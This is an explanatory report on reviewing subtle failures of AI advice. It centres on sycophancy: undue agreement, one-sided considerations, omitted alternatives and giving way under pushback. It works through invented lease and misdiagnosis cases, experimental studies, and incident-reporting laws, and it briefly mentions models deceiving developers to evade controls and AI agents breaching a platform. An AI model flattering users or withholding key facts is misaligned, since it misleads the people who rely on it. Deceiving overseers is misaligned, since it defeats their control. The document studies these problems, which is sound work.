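# Incident Reporting and After-Action Review for Subtle Failures of AI Advice

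## What a subtle advisory failure is

A subtle advisory failure is AI advice that pushes a decision away from what the evidence supports without an error the user would readily notice. People now bring business, medical, legal and personal decisions to chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Their advice can mislead through what it stresses and what it leaves out, even when every sentence is true, though much of the worry about it concerns plainly false answers. Organizations have long used incident reports and reviews to learn from equipment that breaks and procedures that people skip. These methods fit biased advice poorly because nothing breaks and the person who took the advice was often glad to have it.

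In an invented case, the operations director of a distribution company leans toward leasing a second warehouse. Volume has grown for two years, the current building is crowded every autumn, and a landlord is offering a five-year lease. She tells the company's AI assistant that she is about to go ahead, attaches her plan and asks for a review. The assistant replies that the plan is sound, compliments the growth forecast and suggests two changes to the moving schedule. She signs the lease. Nothing in the reply is false, but it doesn't mention that the crowding lasts ten weeks a year or that the company could rent overflow space for those weeks.

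The director's initial leaning is the preference for the lease that she held before she opened the chat. If the assistant sided with that preference, or praised it, beyond what the evidence supports, the advice showed undue agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. If she accepted a review she had reason to question, that was overreliance. Automation bias, an older term from aviation research, means much the same thing. The developer is the company that built the model, and the deployer is her employer, which put it to use.

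An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though each law and database defines the term differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions require harm that has already happened. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone caught it. The company would have had a near miss if someone in finance had noticed the ten-week pattern on the day before the signing.

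To find out later whether the assistant misled her, the company would need a decision record, which logs her initial leaning, the AI conversation, her final choice and the result. It could run a replay test, which puts the same question to the same model many times with her stated opinion removed or reversed. Log screening, an automated search of stored conversations for signs of biased advice, might show whether her colleagues had received similar replies. In an after-action review, a structured discussion first developed by the US Army, the people involved would work out what they intended, what happened, why, and what to change. They would have to watch for outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result, and hindsight bias, which is believing afterward that the result was foreseeable.

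### Advice, decision and outcome

Biased advice, a biased decision and a bad outcome can each occur without the others. If the new warehouse stands half empty, people will be tempted to blame the assistant, though its advice may have been unbiased. If the warehouse fills up, they will probably forget that anyone asked the assistant, and so could overlook biased advice.

If the assistant praises the plan but the director prefers a logistics consultant's analysis and rents overflow space instead, the advice is biased but the decision isn't. If the assistant describes the seasonal pattern and the cheaper option fairly, but the director loves the building, skims the reply and signs anyway, the decision is biased through no fault of the assistant. The outcome can also be bad when nobody reasoned badly. For example, the crowding might last all year, the assistant's review might be balanced, and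 the director might weigh it carefully, only for the company's largest customer to go bankrupt three months after she signs.

The opposite case matters most for reporting. The assistant gives its slanted review, the director signs because of it, and then a competitor closes and its customers fill the new building. The advice and the decision were both biased, but the result was excellent, so no one would think of filing a report.

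### The two links

Undue agreement biases a decision only if the advice shifted toward the user's opinion and that advice changed the decision or the confidence behind it. Reviewers can easily find evidence of the shift and then assume that it affected the decision.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, show why that assumption is unsafe. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a pool of 30, asked which way they were leaning, and then let some of them talk to a chatbot. On average, the chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved choices away from the initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. This shift was smaller when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more agreeable. So the chatbot's agreement did push people toward their initial leanings, but the useful information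 in the same replies had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. AI advisors affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of chats and human advisors in 47 percent, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. A transcript full of agreement is therefore evidence about the advice, but not about its effect on the person's decision.

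Confidence belongs in the account because more confident people may act differently even when they make the same choice. The director who would have signed anyway might now sign for ten years instead of five, or give up the break clause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a less agreeable model. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right. They also trusted it more and rated its answers higher, which helps explain why complaints are rare. The study measured opinions and intentions, not later behavior.

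### Forms that biased advice takes

Six forms cover most of what an organization is likely to meet, and a single reply can combine several of them.

- Undue agreement. The assistant calls the lease sound because the director favors it, and would have raised doubts if she had not. Praise is a close relative: in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), agreement means adopting the user's position, while excessive praise mostly means exaggerating the quality of the user's work.
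- One-sided choice of considerations. The reply gives four reasons for the lease and one against, when her own files would support four on each side.
- Omitted alternatives. The assistant compares the lease with doing nothing and never mentions overflow space.
- Unwarranted confidence. It writes that demand will "comfortably" fill the building, on two years of data.
- Anchoring on a number. It suggests 20 percent annual growth, and the director's own lower forecast drifts upward.
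- Giving way when the user pushes back. It first warns about the ten quiet months, she answers that it does not understand the business, and it withdraws the warning without having learned anything new.

Omission is the subtle failure that a check for errors is most likely to miss. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) grades replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and places omission on the agreeing side of neutral. That seems right for the warehouse case, because a review that leaves out the main alternative in effect supports the plan.

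A one-sided selection of true facts can mislead even a careful reader, and Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how. Suppose a person has seen some evidence d₀, settles on a hypothesis, and asks for more. On receiving new evidence d₁ she should revise her belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

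The rule works if d₁ comes from the world at large. But if the assistant picks d₁ to fit the hypothesis she has just told it, she treats d₁ as independent support even though her own question produced it. Averaged across many such people, beliefs stay where the original evidence left them, but each person becomes more confident in the idea she started with. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in which people had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers must be even). Of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it.

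When advice is a number, the weight of advice directly measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward that number, as a share of the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the director first expects 10 percent growth, the assistant suggests 20 and she settles on 15, the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7 percent of cases experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI.

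Moving about halfway toward advice is reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so a high weight is not in itself a fault. With AI advice, independence is the condition most in doubt, because language models also shift their estimates toward a number they have seen, an effect that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces inside the models. A director who includes her own forecast in her question may get back a slightly adjusted version of it and mistake it for a second opinion.

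In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) used scripted conversations to test whether 60 models would give way to a user who repeats the same demand over four turns. In one script, which resembles the warehouse case, the user wants the model to endorse a five-year storefront lease at three and a half times last month's revenue. Models gave way in 22 percent of conversations in one set of scripts and 34 percent in a trickier set that included the lease. Newer models gave way less. These rates do not describe business advice alone, because the scripts also include requests for fake reviews and a false doctor's note. Parikh also counts an apology for having warned the user as giving way, which some readers will find strict. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least equipped to see that the model's retraction is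 wrong.

### The contrast with an invented court citation

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, and lawyers have included these citations in court filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts the first case to become notorious, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York issued a sanctions order in June 2023 and attached one of the fake decisions to it. This failure of AI advice is serious but easy to establish, because a citation names the parties, a court and a year, and anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case.

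Other people also have a reason to look for such errors. In a later New York case, a judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about such material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. By the legal-technology vendor Vaquill's count, the list had reached 2,184 cases in October 2026. It includes only errors that someone caught and a court wrote about. Courts also find it harder to sort out a real case that a filing misdescribes than one that a model made up.

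The director has none of this protection. "The plan is sound" contains nothing she could look up, and no opponent reads the reply to discredit it. Nothing in the reply shows her that the assistant left out a sentence about overflow space.

### Why training on approval can produce agreement

Developers commonly refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed that last step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct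 it, even light training of this kind makes endorsement more common, so a slight preference for agreement among raters can become a stronger tendency in the chatbot.

It is less clear how strong that taste is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human comparisons and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often largest where the user was right. Human approval is probably one of several causes of the fault. The same researchers found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, and the deployer often chooses whether to include such a profile. The fault can reach the public, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

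### When the AI agrees and the user is right

Now suppose the crowding lasts all year and overflow space costs more, so the lease is the correct choice. An assistant that says the plan is sound is then giving good advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as genuine only when the user's claim is true, so a model that echoes "18 − 12 = 6" agrees genuinely, but one that echoes "18 − 12 = 5" does not.

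No one knows on the day a lease is signed whether it was the right choice, so the warehouse case needs a different test. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions. The user has signaled a view, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less rigorous, such as in its scrutiny of the premises, honesty about uncertainty or coverage of the alternatives. A reply can meet all three without a factual error, but warmth or well-founded agreement does not meet them. Li, Barry and colleagues have tried the conditions on only 48 examples, but a reviewer can look for them before the result is known.

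In a harder version, the lease is right, but the assistant would have approved any plan the director favored, including staying put. This was a near miss rather than a subtle advisory failure, because nothing pushed her away from the evidence, but the same assistant would have approved a bad lease just as readily. She could not have told the two versions apart from the reply, which might be identical in both. They differ in the answer she would have received if she had leaned the other way. Some of the evaluations that *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reviews test for this by changing the user's stance while keeping the task fixed.

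Treating every agreeable reply as a fault would also be a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a separate label, inappropriate pushback, for strongly challenging a valid claim. It would apply to an assistant that talked the director out of a lease her figures supported.

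## How far agreeable AI advice changes decisions

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people make worse decisions with an assistant that would approve any plan they favored. In the largest experiment, people who talked to an ordinary chatbot ended up further from their initial leaning than people who decided alone. In another, an agreeable chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. Both results can be true, mostly because the researchers compared agreeable AI with different things.

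### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 decisions from an earlier economics study, which kept them from choosing tasks that suited a particular answer. Some tasks had a correct solution, such as working out a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most had real money at stake.

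The researchers recruited American adults online in March 2026. For each task, participants answered two comprehension questions and then said which of two directions they were leaning. The researchers assigned the tasks at random, so that each person decided three or four alone, three or four after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and three or four after talking to one instructed to be more agreeable. Each chat lasted about three minutes and opened with a ready-made, editable message that described the task and gave the participant's leaning.

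To measure the effect, the researchers compared people who leaned up (toward sending the stranger a substantial amount, say) with people who leaned down. Let U and D be the average choices of the two groups:

change in the gap = (U with chat − D with chat) − (U without chat − D without chat)

A positive number means that the chat moved the groups further apart, each in the direction it already favored, and a negative number means that it moved them closer together. Without a chat, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the average choice of those who leaned up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the average choice of those who leaned down by 0.103. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

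The estimate was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks, though clearly so in only ten. The chatbot seemed to push people's answers further apart in only one task, which asked what they would pay for two bags of coffee, and that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimates did not differ detectably between moral tasks and other tasks, or between complex tasks and simple ones.

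The result is less reliable for decisions with only two options, such as whether to sign a lease. People who have already picked one option can only switch to the other, so a chat that merely made choices more random would also bring the groups' choices closer together. Three of the 30 tasks had only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

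Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the results. About 85 percent correctly expected the chatbot to favor the user's leaning. But 82 percent also expected it to push people further toward their leanings, and only 10 percent predicted an effect in the opposite direction as large as the real one. Six of the 249 correctly predicted both that the chat would draw people together and that its agreeableness would reduce this effect.

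### Why a biased chatbot could still help

On average, 62 percent of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. A person who leans one way has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so the other 38 percent are more likely to be new to them. One participant was leaning toward taking on more paid jobs counting digits in a table. The chatbot replied that more jobs could mean more money, and added that "those repetitive tasks can feel longer than you expect." The participant then asked how long each job would take.

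Other results fit this explanation. In tasks with a correct solution, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had decided alone. The more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their leanings than the ordinary one did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were recoiling from flattery. Extra thinking time is not a good explanation either, because the effect was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

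The more agreeable chatbot differed from the ordinary one by a single sentence in its system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. The sentence told it to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. The share of supporting considerations rose from 62 to 77 percent, and the movement away from initial leanings shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from no effect. An organization that tells its assistant to be encouraging could lose much of the benefit of the advice in the same way, without meaning to bias it.

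After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were also more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct solution and 0.12 in the others. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the advice informative. But it is weak evidence that the advice was good, because the more agreeable chatbot raised certainty further while reducing errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, average confidence was 82.7 with AI advice and 78.7 with no advice, a gap that could easily be chance.

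The evidence of better decisions therefore comes from the tasks with a correct solution. In the other tasks, the experiment shows only that people moved away from their leanings, and a person whose leaning was right can make a worse decision by doing so.

The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement with the user did, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three. So in the warehouse case, the compliment on the growth forecast probably matters less than the failure to mention overflow space. Participants who named flattery as a downside of AI were affected about as much as those who did not. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than less frequent users, so heavy users did not appear to be the most vulnerable.

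### Quarrels in which the user may be wrong

Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal disputes, where agreement is more obviously dangerous. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 contains three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

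The agreeable replies made people rate themselves as more in the right in all three experiments, by 62, 43 and 25 percent. They also made people less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where that willingness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote a message to the other person, which was the study's closest measure of behavior. Half of those who had received agreeable replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

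The researchers tested two changes that an organization might hope would protect people. In one experiment, they wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. In another, they told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Neither change made a detectable difference to how much the agreement influenced people's judgment. People trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but followed it just as much. An "AI-generated" label would probably not have helped the operations director much.

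However, everyone in these experiments received a reply that either agreed with them or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of agreeable and critical advice, but not how either compares with receiving no advice.

Suppose people rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right after an agreeable chat and 4 after a critical one. If they would have given themselves 4 without any chat, the agreeable chatbot raised their rating by a point. If they would have given themselves 5, the agreeable chatbot did no harm, and the critical one made them reconsider. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases, so it can't show which chatbot changed people's ratings.

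Chatbots can also contribute more to some decisions than to others. A chatbot helping with a tax bill can do the arithmetic, whatever answer the user hopes for. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and what's missing is mostly the other person's side. It could still ask about that side, but Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A business plan falls in between, because the chatbot can check the arithmetic in a forecast but may have no information about doubts in the finance department.

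### Novices who start with a wrong idea

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports the most striking harm, in an experiment that asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used one chatbot that endorsed misconceptions and another that corrected them, with the order and the pairing of task and chatbot balanced across the group.

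With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the endorsing chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which was statistically no better than leaving the program alone. Results varied widely between students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Students brought similar numbers of wrong ideas to the two chatbots and relied on them about equally often, but they spent 47 percent of their working time following unhelpful advice from the endorsing chatbot, compared with 3 percent for the correcting one.

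One student asked the endorsing chatbot a question based on a mistake, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the mistaken idea, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterward. Another student, who used the correcting chatbot, dismissed its accurate diagnosis, didn't make the repair it suggested, and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

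In interviews, 17 of the 24 students described no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were. Some who did sense a difference blamed their own questions. Users who think the mistake was their own will not report the chatbot.

Bo and colleagues designed the two chatbots to contrast sharply. A separate model, which had the list of planted mistakes, identified what each student had misunderstood and passed this on to both chatbots. One had instructions to agree with the student anyway, while the other was free to use the information and usually corrected the mistake. Ordinary assistants have no such list, so the correcting chatbot was better informed than most real ones, and the endorsing chatbot was more persistently wrong. No students worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether using the endorsing chatbot was worse than using no AI.

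In pilot runs, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked something open, such as "tell me what's wrong with the code." The researchers therefore had students write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from those. The warehouse director also started from her own view, without being asked to, when she told the assistant that she was about to go ahead.

### Comparing like with like

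Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with versions instructed to be more or less agreeable, but had no group without AI. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with a chatbot, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer in a test, the candid version was right at the end 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most agreeable one 9 percent. Yet the participants' opinions changed in 36 to 39 percent of discussions with each version, and the differences were not significant.

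Candor seemed to affect confidence. People became less sure of their opinion in 14 percent of discussions with the candid chatbot and 4 percent with the ordinary one. The two agreeable versions fell in between, which is hard to explain if agreement alone keeps people confident. The overall result was borderline once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's feedback, and the final drafts were about equally good with every version. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small effects could have gone unnoticed.

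The experiments line up better when sorted by what they compared.

| Experiment | AI that people used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | No chat | Choices moved away from initial leanings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More agreeable chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Choices stayed closer to initial leanings |
| Maier and colleagues | AI advisor | No advice | No significant change in donations |
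| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeable chatbot | Critical chatbot | People surer they were right |
| Bo and colleagues | Endorsing chatbot | Correcting chatbot | Misconceptions survived and work suffered |
| Naveed and Fain | Agreeable chatbots | Ordinary chatbot | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |

Ordinary chatbots did no detectable harm on average compared with no AI, and sometimes helped. Agreeable chatbots mostly kept people closer to where they had started than less agreeable ones did. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made both comparisons. Its more agreeable chatbot left the two groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, an effect in the same direction as the one Cheng and colleagues found.

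Political opinions seem to follow the same pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues studied four divisive issues and found no effect from standard models, but some shifts in attitude from models instructed to be more or less agreeable.

The number puzzle of Batista and Griffiths is an exception. People who worked with an ordinary chatbot discovered the rule far less often than people who saw random examples. But the random examples were unbiased evidence that could contradict a wrong guess, and many people who decide alone do not have such evidence.

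The task matters as well as the comparison. Naveed and Fain cite *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?*, a 2026 conference paper on AI-assisted decision-making by Zejian Li, Jiaman Pan and colleagues, among studies in which the effects of agreement depended on the task and on how the AI expressed its agreement. A single figure for "the effect of sycophancy" would therefore mean little.

### Averages and the cases worth reviewing

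An organization that gives its staff an ordinary assistant should probably expect better decisions on average and worse ones in some cases. Suppose managers at a hundred companies each ask an assistant about a lease they already favor. It talks twenty of them out of a bad lease, talks five into signing a bad one they would otherwise have dropped, and doesn't change the other decisions. The decisions are better on average, but five companies are worse off because of the assistant.

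Rosbach and colleagues tested pathology experts and found that, with AI advice, they became more accurate overall but sometimes gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have no reason to search for those cases.

An experiment also cannot identify which people a chatbot harmed. Each participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's study faced a given task once, either with a chat or without, so the researchers could compare groups but could not know what any one person would have done otherwise. An employer has even less to go on, because everyone who made the decision may have used the assistant, which leaves no comparison group. A favorable average from someone else's experiment does not show that the advice the director received was harmless.

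The experiments suggest looking first at cases where the user has stated a mistaken view and knows too little to notice the mistake, since harm seems most likely there. It is likelier still when the system prompt tells the assistant to be encouraging, or when the assistant has little information beyond what the user supplied. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that agreement may do more damage where a person's identity or ego is at stake. A director who has argued for the new warehouse in three management meetings is closer to that situation than someone deciding how many tables of digits to count.

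These are reasonable guesses about priority, but no experiment described here tested them in a workplace, and very little of the evidence comes from people doing their jobs. Online volunteers and undergraduates made most of the decisions, usually for small sums and after a few minutes of conversation. A lease takes weeks and involves colleagues and lawyers, and the director may consult the assistant a dozen times. Repeated chats could give her more chances to hear an objection or to have the same opinion confirmed.

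Researchers closer to business describe the same gap. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) set out to evaluate the risk of sycophancy in managerial decision support, which it described as untested. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found little research on how a user's input shapes an AI's feedback over a long exchange, and called its experiment on the question preliminary. It describes students who defer to an AI's feedback without realizing how much that feedback depends on what they told the AI earlier.

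Professional knowledge might protect people, since an expert can spot an omission that a novice would miss. But the pathologists still abandoned some of their own estimates, which suggests that the protection is incomplete, although they were reading images for a study and the AI gave them a number rather than an argument. Nobody yet knows precisely how often agreeable advice changes a manager's decision, or how much harm results.

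## Why incident rules and databases miss biased advice

An organization would find very little in incident reports about how often AI advice goes wrong, although airlines and hospitals use such reports to help track how often things go wrong. As of December 2026, no AI incident rule or public database clearly covers the warehouse case, and several would leave out a similar case in which a patient is seriously harmed.

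That second case is also invented. A hospital doctor sees a woman of 60 with pain between her shoulder blades and decides she has strained a muscle. He types his findings and diagnosis into an AI assistant and asks for a quick check. The assistant replies that this kind of pain is common after lifting, lists three findings that support a strain and suggests a painkiller. His notes also recorded a sharp difference in blood pressure between her arms, which can be a sign of a tear in the body's main artery, but the assistant doesn't mention it. He sends her home, and an ambulance brings her back that night. She survives, but the delay has made her operation longer and permanently damaged her kidneys.

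Suppose the company is unlucky, and the new building stands half empty for most of the year. The company then loses money on it until the lease runs out.

### The OECD definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published an influential definition of an AI incident in 2024. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term AI hazard for an event that could cause such harm but has not.

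The misdiagnosis probably counts. The definition covers ordinary use as well as malfunction, so nobody has to show that the assistant broke down, and the word "indirectly" covers cases where a doctor's decision comes between the reply and the injury. The lease is harder to classify because it costs the company money without damaging any property. The definition has no legal force, so it doesn't require anyone to report anything.

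### Europe's rule on serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the supervising authority in the country where they happened. Four kinds of harm count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or involved unlawful conduct that harmed people across several member states.

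The lease case doesn't meet the first condition because the assistant isn't a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of such systems, and reviewing a company's warehouse plan resembles none of them.

It is less clear whether the rules cover the misdiagnosis. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) accepts that an AI system can cause harm through a person who follows its advice. In one example, an incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In both examples, the AI makes the mistake and the doctor follows it. None of the draft's examples of indirect causation involves an AI agreeing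 with a doctor's mistake.

This matters because the draft counts an incident as a cause only if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The doctor would probably have ordered a scan if the assistant had pointed out the uneven blood pressure, but he would probably still have sent her home if he had never consulted it. So the reply caused the injury compared with a better reply, but not compared with no reply, and the draft doesn't specify which comparison applies. It also excludes "unexpected errors by the system-users." A developer could argue that the doctor overlooked something in his own notes, and the hospital could answer that overreliance on AI is too well known to be unexpected.

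The reporting rules also leave gaps that depend on the type of product. If the assistant is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under medical-device law. That law defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or deterioration in the device, though it also covers some user errors that result from the device's design. A general chatbot that isn't sold for diagnosis is probably not a high-risk system.

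Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports soon. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their providers' main duties. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the regulation doesn't postpone it by name, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, it has little to apply to until the classification rules start. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting itself, and the law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will stay exempt until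 their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The final guidance appears to be late too. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected it to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still describes it as a draft in a list that takes account of the July amendments. It is therefore still unclear what the EU will finally say about a person who follows wrong advice.

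One European rule already in force requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 changes did not change the timetable for these developers. If the doctor used a chatbot built on such a model, the model's developer might have to report the injury. But the developer would first have to hear about it, and neither the doctor nor the patient has much reason to tell them.

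### American rules

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents." The term covers four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of mass casualties or enormous losses, results in actual harm;
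- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

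Neither hypothetical case comes close to qualifying as an incident under the law. The misdiagnosis would not qualify even if the patient had died, because nobody interfered with the model's weights, its developer never lost control of it, and a single death is not a catastrophe under the law's definition.

New York's RAISE Act will not change this. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but lawmakers replaced it with California's definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the act and a similar Illinois law both take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. They add that no AI breakout has clearly met the bar so far, including the breach of the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI agents.

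Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 does not require harm, but it still misses both cases. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. The incident counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The director's assistant and the doctor's assistant both stayed within their limits and did what their users asked.

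### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is public and has a broader scope. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The misdiagnosis would count, even if a nurse had noticed the blood pressure readings before the patient left. The lease might count if the editors accepted a company's financial loss as harm.

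A similar collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public." The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm. "Loss" describes the lease better than any term in the other definitions, but this loss was neither sudden nor public.

| Rule or database | Status in December 2026 | Bad lease | Confirmed misdiagnosis |
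|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Voluntary | Doubtful | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | No | Depends on the product and on the test of cause |
| EU duty for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | No | Possibly, if the developer learns of it |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | No | No |
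| US federal guidance | Voluntary | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | Doubtful | Yes, if someone submits it |
| AIAAIC Repository | Voluntary | No | Only if it becomes public |

### How subtle cases drop out

Even where a definition could be stretched to cover biased advice, the rules and databases tend to exclude it because they set a threshold of harm, require a distinct event or a known cause, or depend on press coverage.

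The harm threshold excludes most business decisions. Under the European Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A half-empty warehouse can still serve its purpose, so it would not qualify. The threshold also excludes biased advice that happened to turn out well. If the woman's uneven blood pressure had had a harmless cause, the assistant would have left out the same warning, but nobody would have been hurt. A collection of serious incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant gives biased advice, because which cases enter it depends on luck.

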